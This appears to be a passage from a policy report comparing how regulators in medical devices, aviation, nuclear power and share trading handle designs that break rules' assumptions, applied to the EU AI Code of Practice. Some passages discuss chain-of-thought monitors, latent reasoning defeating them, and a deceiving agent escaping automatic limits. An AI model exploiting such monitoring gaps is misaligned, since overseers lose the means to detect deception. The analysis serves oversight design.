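In 1990, Congress told FDA to set a schedule for requiring premarket approval of the remaining class III devices. FDA published its final order for metal-on-metal total hips in February 2016. The order required manufacturers to stop selling these hips until they had approval, and FDA's page lists no approved metal-on-metal total hip on the US market. The temporary exception from 1976 had lasted 40 years because nothing in it forced FDA to end it.

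### The dispute over 510(k)

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that, with some exceptions, the process "is not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices". Clearance means that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate. Most chains of predicates end at a device that was on sale before 1976, and the FDA had sorted those devices into classes by type without assessing each one. The report recommended replacing the process once the FDA had enough information to design a better one.

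It also reported that about 15 percent of the class II and III submissions decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and that FDA found 99.5 percent of these equivalent. That figure may overstate FDA's leniency, because makers can withdraw weak applications or avoid the route when they expect to fail. Still, it suggests that a difference in technology rarely disqualified a device from the 510(k) route.

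Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the process as the right approach for most devices. By his count, 98 percent of the devices that need review before sale go through it. Comparing a new device with an existing one lets FDA use what it already knows about that type of device, and its guidance calls for more evidence when the differences could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Requiring a full trial for every modified infusion pump would delay improvements, some of which make pumps safer.

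The Institute of Medicine saw no public health crisis, and thought that long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them. But it found the data on devices after sale too poor to show how safe they were, so the lack of a visible crisis is weak evidence of safety. National registries in Australia and Britain drew attention to the ASR XL's failures, which a country without a registry could have missed for longer.

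FDA has since tightened the comparison. In its 2014 guidance, it rejected "split predicates", where a maker takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018) covers devices whose technology differs from the predicate's, and a later FDA draft clarifies when a maker may need clinical data. These changes improve individual comparisons but don't require anyone to check the whole chain of predicates.

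A maker can cite as a predicate a device that another company has voluntarily recalled, unless FDA ordered it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices have a recalled predicate. Redberg wants randomised trials for all high-risk devices, and notes in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial.

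### Software and the fixed product

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retina, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Unlike earlier software that helped doctors read such images, IDx-DR doesn't need a doctor to read them. *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms* lists it as a De Novo device from 2018.

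FDA's order created a category for such software. The special controls require clinical evidence of accuracy, training for users, and a protocol that describes the level of technical change that could affect safety or effectiveness. Another company could then apply for 510(k) clearance with IDx-DR as the predicate, as Eyenuk did for its EyeArt software in 2020.

The protocol was needed because device law assumed that a product changes little after clearance. A maker that changes it significantly has to apply again. That is reasonable for a hip implant, which may keep the same design for years, but a software company may want to retrain its model every month. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 510(k) clearance took a median of 151 days in 2024. If every monthly update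 needed clearance, about five would be waiting at any time. IDx-DR avoided the problem because FDA authorised a locked version that did not learn from its patients.

FDA's first attempt at a general solution was the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Roche. FDA planned to assess how well a company develops and monitors its software, then review its individual products more lightly. During the pilot, the products still had to meet the ordinary legal requirements, so FDA could not fully test whether a company's good record can replace part of a review. FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and reported that it would need new authority from Congress to run such a programme.

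Congress gave FDA a narrower power that December. Section 515C (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Unlike Pre-Cert, this requires FDA to judge a particular product and particular changes.

### A change control plan step by step

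FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) is draft guidance for devices in general, and FDA has separate guidance for AI. Both ask for a description of the changes, a protocol for testing them and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells retina software that works with one model of camera. Its plan might proceed as follows:

1. The company lists the planned changes. It will retrain the software to work with two other cameras, and every clinic will receive the same update.
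2. It writes the test protocol. This specifies where the new images will come from, how the company will keep test images out of the training data, and the pass mark. For example, the software must detect disease in at least 90 percent of affected eyes with each new camera, and do no worse than before with the old one. The protocol also covers how the company will release the update and inform users.
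3. It assesses the impact of the changes, separately and together. Retraining for new cameras could make the software miss disease in images from the old one, so the company explains how its tests would catch that.
4. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. It may require labelling, performance standards for the changes, and a notification if the device does not work as intended.
5. The company retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company releases it and keeps the records.

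The plan covers only the changes it describes, and only if the updated device passes its tests. If an update fails, the company cannot simply lower the pass mark. Looking for glaucoma would fall outside the plan because it is a new use, and so would switching to a new type of neural network, because that is a different change from retraining the old one. The ordinary rules apply to anything outside the plan, and the company must submit a new application if the change is significant enough.

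The U.S. Code also requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product cleared by promising to improve it. Only the version that FDA reviewed can be a predicate, so a competitor cannot use a later version updated under the plan as the baseline for its own device.

A plan covers changes that the maker decides to make, so it does not suit an agent whose notes grow in ways nobody planned. The AI Act's exemption for systems that keep learning does not suit such an agent either.

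Few makers used the new option in its early years. Almarie and colleagues found plans in 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that FDA authorised in 2024, or 17 percent. They suggest that makers were unsure how to put a plan into practice, and the guidance was also recent. Of the 141 different predicates cited for these devices, 50 did not use machine learning. Only 29 percent of the public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). Outsiders therefore could not use most of the summaries to check how a new device compared with its predicate.

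### Generative AI

Change control plans work best when the maker controls the model and can test its output against a known answer. A device built on a language model may give free-text answers to almost any question. The model may also belong to another company, which updates it on its own schedule.

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. Between those meetings, FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including after sale. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026) and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper imposes no requirements and shows only which options the agency is considering.

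One proposal would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants FDA to refine it. The Chamber notes that generative AI devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The approach would make the amount of human oversight an explicit part of the risk assessment instead of a hidden assumption. FDA would still need evidence that the doctor or nurse actually checks the output.

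The paper also proposes master files for foundation models. A model's developer could voluntarily give FDA confidential information to use when assessing devices built on the model. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this with the drug industry, where the maker of a gel capsule may want to disclose its ingredients to the regulator but not to customers.

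Master files would help where the company responsible for a device has no access to the model's training records. But a developer may replace its model far more often than a capsule maker changes its recipe. The file would have to identify the exact version in each device, and the developer would have to report changes before they reached patients. A voluntary system cannot guarantee either. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views.

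### A category that later makers can use

Nuro's exemption applied only to Nuro. The De Novo decision on IDx-DR also began with one company whose product did not fit the existing rules, but it created a device category that Eyenuk could use two years later.

De Novo also partly addresses predicate creep. FDA assesses the first device's safety and effectiveness, so the chain begins with a product that has been evaluated. The special controls apply to every later device in the category. The tenth maker may choose the ninth device as its predicate, but it still has to provide the evidence that the controls require. If those controls include a fixed performance standard, a series of small declines cannot take a later device below it.

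The first company to take a new type of device through De Novo spends more time and money than its competitors, which can use the shorter 510(k) route once the category exists. Median review time in 2024 was 372 days for De Novo, more than twice as long as for 510(k). This gives companies a reason to look for a predicate even when their product is new. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval.

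A new category can also rest on weak evidence. Neuronetics, which makes a device that treats depression with magnetic pulses, first claimed that it was equivalent to electroconvulsive therapy, but FDA rejected the claim. In the company's trial, patients who received the treatment did 1.7 points better on a 60-point scale than those who received a sham. The difference became statistically significant only after the company excluded six patients who had met the entry criteria. FDA still authorised the device through De Novo for a narrower use. Hines and colleagues cite the case in calling for Congress to repeal the route, or at least for FDA to limit it to low-risk devices.

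Special controls can also contain architectural assumptions, because FDA writes them with the first device in mind. For example, the controls for retina software include training for the people who use it. If a future system photographed the eye without an operator, its maker might have nobody to train, and FDA would need another way to make sure the images were good enough.

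## Special conditions and exemptions in aviation, nuclear power and share trading

The special controls for retina software apply to every later device of the same type. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also writes requirements for new technology, but for one aircraft design at a time. Nuclear regulators have tried to write a single rule for every kind of reactor. In share trading, regulators stopped relying on people to react in time and required automatic limits.

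### Three routes for an aircraft that does not fit

Car makers certify their own vehicles, but aircraft makers need the FAA to approve a design by issuing a type certificate. Under section 21.16 of eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the FAA prescribes special conditions when its regulations lack "adequate or appropriate safety standards" because a design has a novel or unusual feature. The conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations.

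Section 21.21 covers designs that fail to meet an existing standard. The FAA can still issue the certificate if it finds that other factors compensate and provide an equivalent level of safety. An exemption under Part 11 relieves the applicant of a requirement. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking* asks applicants to explain how the exemption would benefit the public. They must also explain why it would not adversely affect safety, or how it would keep safety at least as high as the rule does.

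Suppose a rule requires two emergency exits of a certain width. An airliner with four narrower exits might receive a finding of equivalent safety if passengers could leave it just as fast, and an aircraft that carries only parcels might receive an exemption. If the doors opened by a new mechanism that could jam in a way the rule does not cover, neither measure would address the risk, so the FAA would write a special condition.

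Special conditions usually make approval harder, whereas NHTSA's exemptions make it easier. This may be why section 21.16 has no cap on numbers or expiry date, two of the seven features used to judge the vehicle exemptions.

The FAA normally publishes proposed special conditions for public comment, although the law does not require it to. Under eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures*, it may skip this step if waiting would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, or if the public has already had a chance to comment on substantially identical conditions. The FAA can therefore reuse one design's conditions for later designs without making them a general standard.

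### The Boeing 787 battery

In September 2004, Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the FAA expected the 787 to be the first aircraft in the airliner category with permanently installed lithium-ion batteries. The agency reviewed its battery rules and found that they did not sufficiently address several ways these batteries can fail. One was thermal runaway, in which heat from a failing cell speeds up the reactions that produce the heat.

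The FAA issued nine special conditions for the 787's batteries in September 2007. The second required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The agency had therefore recognised the batteries as a new feature, and written a requirement against the right danger, more than five years before the first battery fire on a 787 in service.

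The weak point was the evidence that the battery met the requirement. Boeing accepted that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells could make that cell overheat and vent smoke, but assumed that the heat would not make the neighbouring cells vent too. The main support for this assumption was one documented test in November 2006, in which the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell. The cell smoked, and its neighbours grew warmer but did not vent.

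That test used an early version of the battery, without the electrical grounding it would have in the aircraft. It also took place at about 10 to 15°C, the temperature of a typical flight, although the battery was rated for up to 70°C. In the same month, another development battery caught fire while engineers were charging it for a different test. Investigators suspected that a cell had short-circuited internally and that at least one other cell had then overcharged.

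Later tests show that these details mattered. Japanese investigators put nails through three 787 batteries. Runaway spread in the two grounded as in the aircraft, one at 70°C and one at 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one at 30°C. The NTSB then tested an ungrounded battery at 70°C, and all the cells failed. In this small sample, either grounding or heat was enough to make the assumption false, and the 2006 test included neither.

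Boeing also underestimated how often a cell would fail. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed, and from this Boeing predicted one venting in about 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston. On 16 January, another failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate:

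Expected events = 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If failures were independent, the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 74,000. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the stresses on the cells in industrial use with those in an aircraft, where the altitude also changes.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that a runaway in one cell would not spread to neighbouring cells, but it did not state this, so the assumption was hidden in the strict sense. As a result, Boeing's specification for the battery contained no requirement for what should happen during a runaway, and no certification test forced a cell into one. FAA engineers and Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA reviewed the assessment, but neither group found the gap. None of the documents that Boeing and the FAA had agreed on linked each special condition to the hazards, assumptions and tests behind it. The NTSB concluded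 that such links would probably have revealed the missing test.

After the second failure the FAA grounded the American 787s, and it approved a redesign in April 2013. Boeing added insulation between the cells, narrowed the battery's voltage range and sealed the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. If a battery fails, a metal disc bursts and lets the heat and gases escape through the duct. The insulation makes the original assumption more likely to hold, while the enclosure protects the aircraft if it does not. This was prudent because nobody had found what started the short circuit, as French investigators pointed out in comments appended to the report.

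The NTSB recommended a certification test that forces a battery cell into thermal runaway in a realistic installation under the worst conditions. It also wanted applicants to discuss their key safety assumptions with the FAA when a design involves special conditions, and a panel of independent experts to advise on new technology early in the process. A joint FAA and Boeing team was less critical, concluding in 2014 that the 787 was soundly designed and that both organisations had effective processes for correcting problems. They corrected the battery problem within about three months, but only after two batteries had failed in service.

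### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

The FAA knew that the 787 battery was something new, but it understood much less about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. When a sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, this software pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. The panel thought that FAA staff would probably have demanded further analysis if they had known the details, because the regulations had never accounted for this use of the stabiliser.

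Boeing's safety work assumed that pilots would quickly counter MCAS if it acted by mistake. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they correct a fault, often for 1 second to recognise it and 3 seconds to react. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to be using these figures to predict how ordinary pilots would behave. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement before a pilot responded was:

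0.27 × (1 + 3) = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could overcome a movement of that size. The panel found no studies to support either figure. The three seconds came from decades-old guidance, written when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects nothing to go wrong. A NASA study of airline pilots found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so the standard assumption went unexamined.

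In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both, a false sensor reading set off MCAS. Its first movement lasted 10 seconds on one flight and 9 on the other. At 0.27 degrees per second, a 9-second movement would cover about 2.4 degrees, more than twice the expected amount. MCAS could also start again 5 seconds after a pilot corrected it. On the first flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

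According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop but received none of the misleading alerts. The crew of an earlier flight on the first aircraft had faced the same problem and landed safely after switching off the electric controls for the stabiliser. They did this only after MCAS had acted several times, whereas Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately.

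The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the pilots had not reacted as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. In September 2019 the board made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then other airliner manufacturers, to consider how every alert that accompanies a fault might affect the pilots' response. It also called for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers provide validated reaction times for each type of failure, and that the FAA be directly involved whenever a design uses a control surface in a new way.

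The four-second figure was wrong for these flights, but investigators could compare it with what happened because it was a number. Article 14 of the AI Act gives no such figure, so a similar error there would be harder to find.

### Nuclear rules written for water

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the country's older power reactors under Part 50 of its regulations. Ordinary water cools nearly all American power reactors, and much of Part 50 assumes that a reactor is water-cooled. Section 50.46, for example, sets limits for emergency cooling, including a maximum temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. A reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt has no such tubes.

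Part 50 states its assumption that reactors are water-cooled. Section 50.46 applies only to water-cooled reactors with certain kinds of fuel and tubing. The general design criteria in Appendix A set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants and serve as guidance for other types. The designer of a different reactor can therefore see which provisions do not apply, but still has to agree with the NRC on replacements.

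Where a requirement covers the new design but does not suit it, the designer can ask for an exemption under section 50.12. The exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defence and security. There must also be "special circumstances", such as when applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose or is not necessary to achieve it. NHTSA considered the purpose of each requirement when it exempted Nuro's delivery vehicle, and section 50.12 makes purpose part of the legal test.

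Other kinds of reactor could therefore proceed under Part 50, one provision at a time. Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled reactor in Colorado, operated until 1989. In December 2023 the NRC issued a construction permit for Hermes, a test reactor that Kairos Power designed to use molten salt as its coolant.

Even a water-cooled design can fail to fit an assumption in Part 50. NuScale planned a plant with up to 12 small reactors, all run from one control room. The table of minimum licensed operators in Section 50.54(m) has no entry for more than two reactors per control room. A plant with a single operating reactor needs four operators per shift, so 12 separate plants would need 48. NuScale first proposed six for the whole plant and later three, arguing that its reactors could shut down and cool themselves without operators or electric power. It tested crews in a simulator, and the NRC accepted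 the smaller crew in 2021.

NuScale justified its assumption about people better than Boeing did for the 737 MAX, because NuScale tested the crew size it proposed. A simulator can still leave out the fault that matters, as Boeing's did. NuScale's first planned American plant was cancelled in November 2023 as costs rose, so it never provided the operating experience that could have confirmed the result.

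### Part 53 and the attempt at a neutral rule

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, required the NRC to write "technology-inclusive" rules for advanced reactors by the end of 2027. NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft of the rules, called Part 53, in March 2023. The commissioners ordered changes a year later, and the agency published a proposed rule in October 2024.

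The proposal started from what any reactor has to do, such as limit the release of radioactive material, and required the designer to show how the plant would do it. Designers would use risk analysis to identify possible accidents and decide which equipment mattered most. A company would justify its staffing with an analysis of the work people at the plant had to do, instead of following a fixed table of operator numbers. NuScale's special arrangement would become an ordinary way to comply.

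Developers complained that the 2023 draft was longer and more demanding than the rules it was meant to improve. A company with a simple reactor might have to produce an elaborate risk analysis, while Part 50 would only have required it to meet a prescribed limit. Some preferred to keep using the older rules, whose difficulties they already understood.

Safety groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued by contrast that risk estimates for reactors with little or no operating history are too uncertain to justify weaker physical barriers or fewer staff. The 787 battery supports their point, since its predicted failure rate also came from equipment used for a different purpose.

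Both complaints arise because a neutral rule does not prescribe a design, so the applicant has to supply more of the argument for safety and the regulator has to judge evidence that may be limited. If the missing evidence is years of operation, more paperwork does not solve the problem.

### Automatic limits in share trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those moments earlier, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. They already had rules for halting the whole market after a large fall, but this fall did not trigger them.

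One automatic limit did work that day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds in the main share-index futures, which are contracts whose price follows the market. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. This is only one case, and the selling might have run out anyway. The pause was about as long as the 737 MAX's designers gave a pilot to deal with a single fault.

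The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January, before the crash, and adopted it that November. It applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so through them. Their systems must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. Some brokers had previously let customers trade in the broker's name without these checks.

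Price bands protect the market from bad orders that get through. In June 2010, exchanges began pausing trading in an individual share after its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. From April 2013 they phased in a stricter system, which prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. People still choose the limits and decide what to do during a pause, but they no longer have to notice the problem in time to stop the first bad trade.

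The evidence that these limits work is good but incomplete. Shares across the market have not collapsed to a cent since 2010, but that year regulators also banned "stub quotes", the absurdly priced offers that traders posted only to meet a duty to quote. Stub quotes account for many of the one-cent trades, so comparing markets before and after 2010 cannot separate the effect of the limits from that of the ban.

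In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The firm's own limits were inadequate, and it lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for breaking Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force. The case supports the idea behind the rule, because people reacted far too slowly, but it also shows that a firm may lack a limit that the law requires.

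Automatic limits can themselves cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands halted trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but the halts made that value harder to work out, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. In June 2024, a fault in the software that publishes the bands halted trading in dozens of shares. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth more than $600,000 each, briefly traded at about $185.

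### Choosing between the three remedies

A rule for one design can be precise, because the regulator knows what it is regulating, and it can be written fairly quickly. The 787's special conditions took three years from Boeing's first meeting with the FAA about the battery, whereas Part 53 took almost six years from statute to proposal. But somebody has to recognise that the design is new before such a rule can be written. A neutral rule covers designs that nobody has thought of yet, so it is better when many different designs are on the way, provided that the regulator has the staff to judge each applicant's evidence.

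An automatic limit requires the least knowledge of how a system works. A price band stops a bad trade whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent placed the order. The 787's burst disc opens no matter what caused the battery to fail, so it was a useful addition to special conditions that had depended on a wrong assumption.

Such limits need something that a machine can measure immediately and a threshold that people can set in advance. Markets have prices, and a company could similarly cap how much an AI agent spends or how many files it deletes in an hour. It has no comparable measurement for whether an agent is deceiving its user, so a limit on deception would have to rely on a monitor's fallible judgement.

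## What AI rules do with a design that does not fit

An aircraft maker whose design does not fit the rules has to go to the FAA before it can deliver anything. An AI developer in the same position usually decides for itself whether a clause applies, whether another method would work as well, or whether its new model is close enough to an old one. It writes down its reasons, which a regulator may or may not read.

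### Reaching the same result by other means

Recital (f) is the closest the Code of Practice comes to a general equivalence clause. It allows a provider to demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are also more efficient. Samwald and colleagues wrote that such innovations should count as advancing the state of the art and merit "consideration for wider adoption".

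Suppose the developer of a latent-reasoning model replaces its chain-of-thought monitor with probes that read activations, and shows that the probes catch as many planted harmful actions as the monitor did. This would fit the recital if the probes cost less to run. If they cost more, the literal wording does not cover them, even though the developer has no chain of thought to monitor instead. A recital also only guides how people read the rest of the document, and this one does not specify who judges the demonstration or how to make it.

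Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep records. A signatory that relies on an innovative method must be able to give the AI Office its justification on request. The signatory therefore needs to have an argument for equivalence, but the AI Office has to know enough to ask for it.

The Code's security rules have a better clause, Measure 6.2, which lets a signatory depart from a listed means of meeting a security objective if its alternative achieves the same objective. Appendix 4 pairs each objective with a means. One objective is to be able to account for every stored copy of a model's weights, and the listed means is a secure register of all the devices and locations that hold them. A company that wrote each customer's knowledge into a separate set of weights might find such a register unworkable and track the copies through their encryption keys instead. It would have to justify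 the substitution in its Model Report, so the AI Office would see the justification without having to request it.

This works because the drafters wrote the objective next to the means. NHTSA had to work out what a mirror was for before it could exempt Nuro, whereas a reader of Appendix 4 can look up the objective. However, nobody has to approve the substitution.

Commitment 6 also lets a provider exempt its own model from all the security measures if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This comparison works only if a model has a single level of capability, which is not true of a design with adjustable recurrent depth. Such a model might be weaker than the downloadable model when it passes data through its layers four times but stronger when it does so 16 times, and a thief could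 choose 16. The Code does not specify which setting to compare.

The AI Act has its own equivalence clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 41*. If the standards bodies refuse a request for a standard, or deliver one that is late or inadequate, the Commission may write "common specifications" instead. A provider that does not follow them must "duly justify" that its technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". "Thereto" could refer to the specifications or to the requirements. This matters for an unusual design, because specifications may describe one way of building a system, while the requirements are mostly about results. Article 41 sets no deadline for anyone to accept or reject the justification.

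Under Article 55(2), providers of systemic-risk models who stay outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". An outsider at least assesses the argument, but the provider can release the model without waiting for the result, and the clause sets no standard beyond the word "adequate".

### Comparison with an earlier model

The Code's category of "similarly safe or safer" models resembles the American route for medical devices that are equivalent to one already on sale. Both let a developer rely on earlier work. The Code calls the older model a safe reference model. For each systemic risk, the provider checks whether the harm could happen in a materially different way, whether benchmark scores have risen, and whether any known difference between the models would materially raise the risk.

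Appendix 2.2 of the Code covers architecture, since "relevant architectural details" come first in the list of such differences. A switch from written to latent reasoning clearly belongs on that list, but it disqualifies the new model only if the provider can foresee that it would materially raise the risk.

A reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. But a model already on the market when the Code was published in July 2025 can be used as a reference model without meeting either requirement, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. US medical device law made the same exception for products on sale before 1976.

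Whether similar chains could form under the Code depends on whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. Appendix 2.1 requires a reference model to have completed the "full" assessment unless it dates from before July 2025. Appendix 2.2 refers to parts of that assessment from which similarly safe models are exempt, which implies that they have not completed it. On this reading, every comparison is made directly with a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025. A provider could reply that a model has completed its assessment once it has met every requirement that applies to it. The first reading suits the Code's purpose better, but the text does not establish which is correct.

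Comparing each model with its predecessor rather than with a fixed reference could make a large practical difference. If a provider treats a 1-point rise on a benchmark as negligible, ten models compared with the same reference can each exceed it by only 1 point, but in a chain where each is compared with the one before, the tenth could exceed the original reference by 10 points. Scores are also the easiest thing to keep in check, and a chain could lose a little legibility at every step without any benchmark showing it.

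The Code improves in one respect on device law, which lets makers cite some recalled products as predicates. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. However, the signatory judges whether the status has been lost.

It must also justify each comparison in the Model Report. The public may learn little about these justifications, because Measure 10.2 does not require a published summary of the report for a similarly safe model.

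### Disclosure

When a design breaks an architectural assumption, the Code relies mainly on the provider telling the AI Office. Three clauses on the content of the Model Report matter most.

Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe, at a high level, the model's architecture and how it differs from the provider's other models on the market, so a move to recurrent depth or latent reasoning should appear in the report. A careful provider could also include the model gaining the ability to plan a cyberattack without written reasoning in its list, under Measure 7.2(2), of conditions that would undermine its safety case.

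Measure 7.5 covers information the AI Office needs to understand how a model changes the wider risk landscape. Its examples include new architectures that substantially improve capabilities or computational efficiency. A design that made oversight harder without making the model more capable or efficient would not match that example. Most of this gap is covered by another example, a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans". A model that writes no chain of thought should also count, although a provider could argue that the example does not apply when there is nothing to read.

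The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send an interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the information under Measures 7.2 and 7.5, but it need not contain the description of the architecture under Measure 7.1. In either case, the AI Office may first read about a new architecture when the public is already using it.

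According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets it request risk mitigations if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. This power is the nearest equivalent to the FAA's special conditions, but someone has to evaluate the model first. The evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In the statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs supported a safety unit of 100. They also wanted a separate team to follow frontier developments, because nobody had that job.

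### Exclusion from a management standard

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out controls that do not fit. The company assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them, and compares those controls with the 38 listed in Annex A of the standard. It then writes a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each control.

For instance, a company that builds everything itself might exclude a control on suppliers. If its agents later call another company's model, the reason for the exclusion no longer holds. A reader of the statement could spot this because that reason is written down.

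Companies that want a certificate also have to show the statement to an outside auditor. Certificates under this voluntary standard normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The auditor checks how the company manages its AI work but does not certify that any model is safe. A company could have a sound procedure for reviewing monitoring tools and still use a monitor that fails on a latent-reasoning model.

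### Revising thresholds, definitions and frameworks

A rule that is out of date can be amended. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the computation threshold and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend that period by three months.

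The Commission decides when a change is necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Legislation on the criteria for systemic risk, which might have included a measure of hidden reasoning, had lower priority in the note. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to exceed it within months.

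Article 51(3) cannot be used to fix a clause in the Code, such as the one on sharing chains of thought. That requires revising the Code itself, which originally took nine months to write. Its chairs proposed reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered still suit the technology. The review could find that a threshold misses routed groups of models, but only the legislature, which receives the department's recommendations, can change the law.

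Developers can change their frameworks in days, without needing permission. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, developers must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if a material change in how they develop models could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. A switch to latent reasoning might qualify. They must send the AI Office the new version within five business days, with a log of what changed and why. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it.

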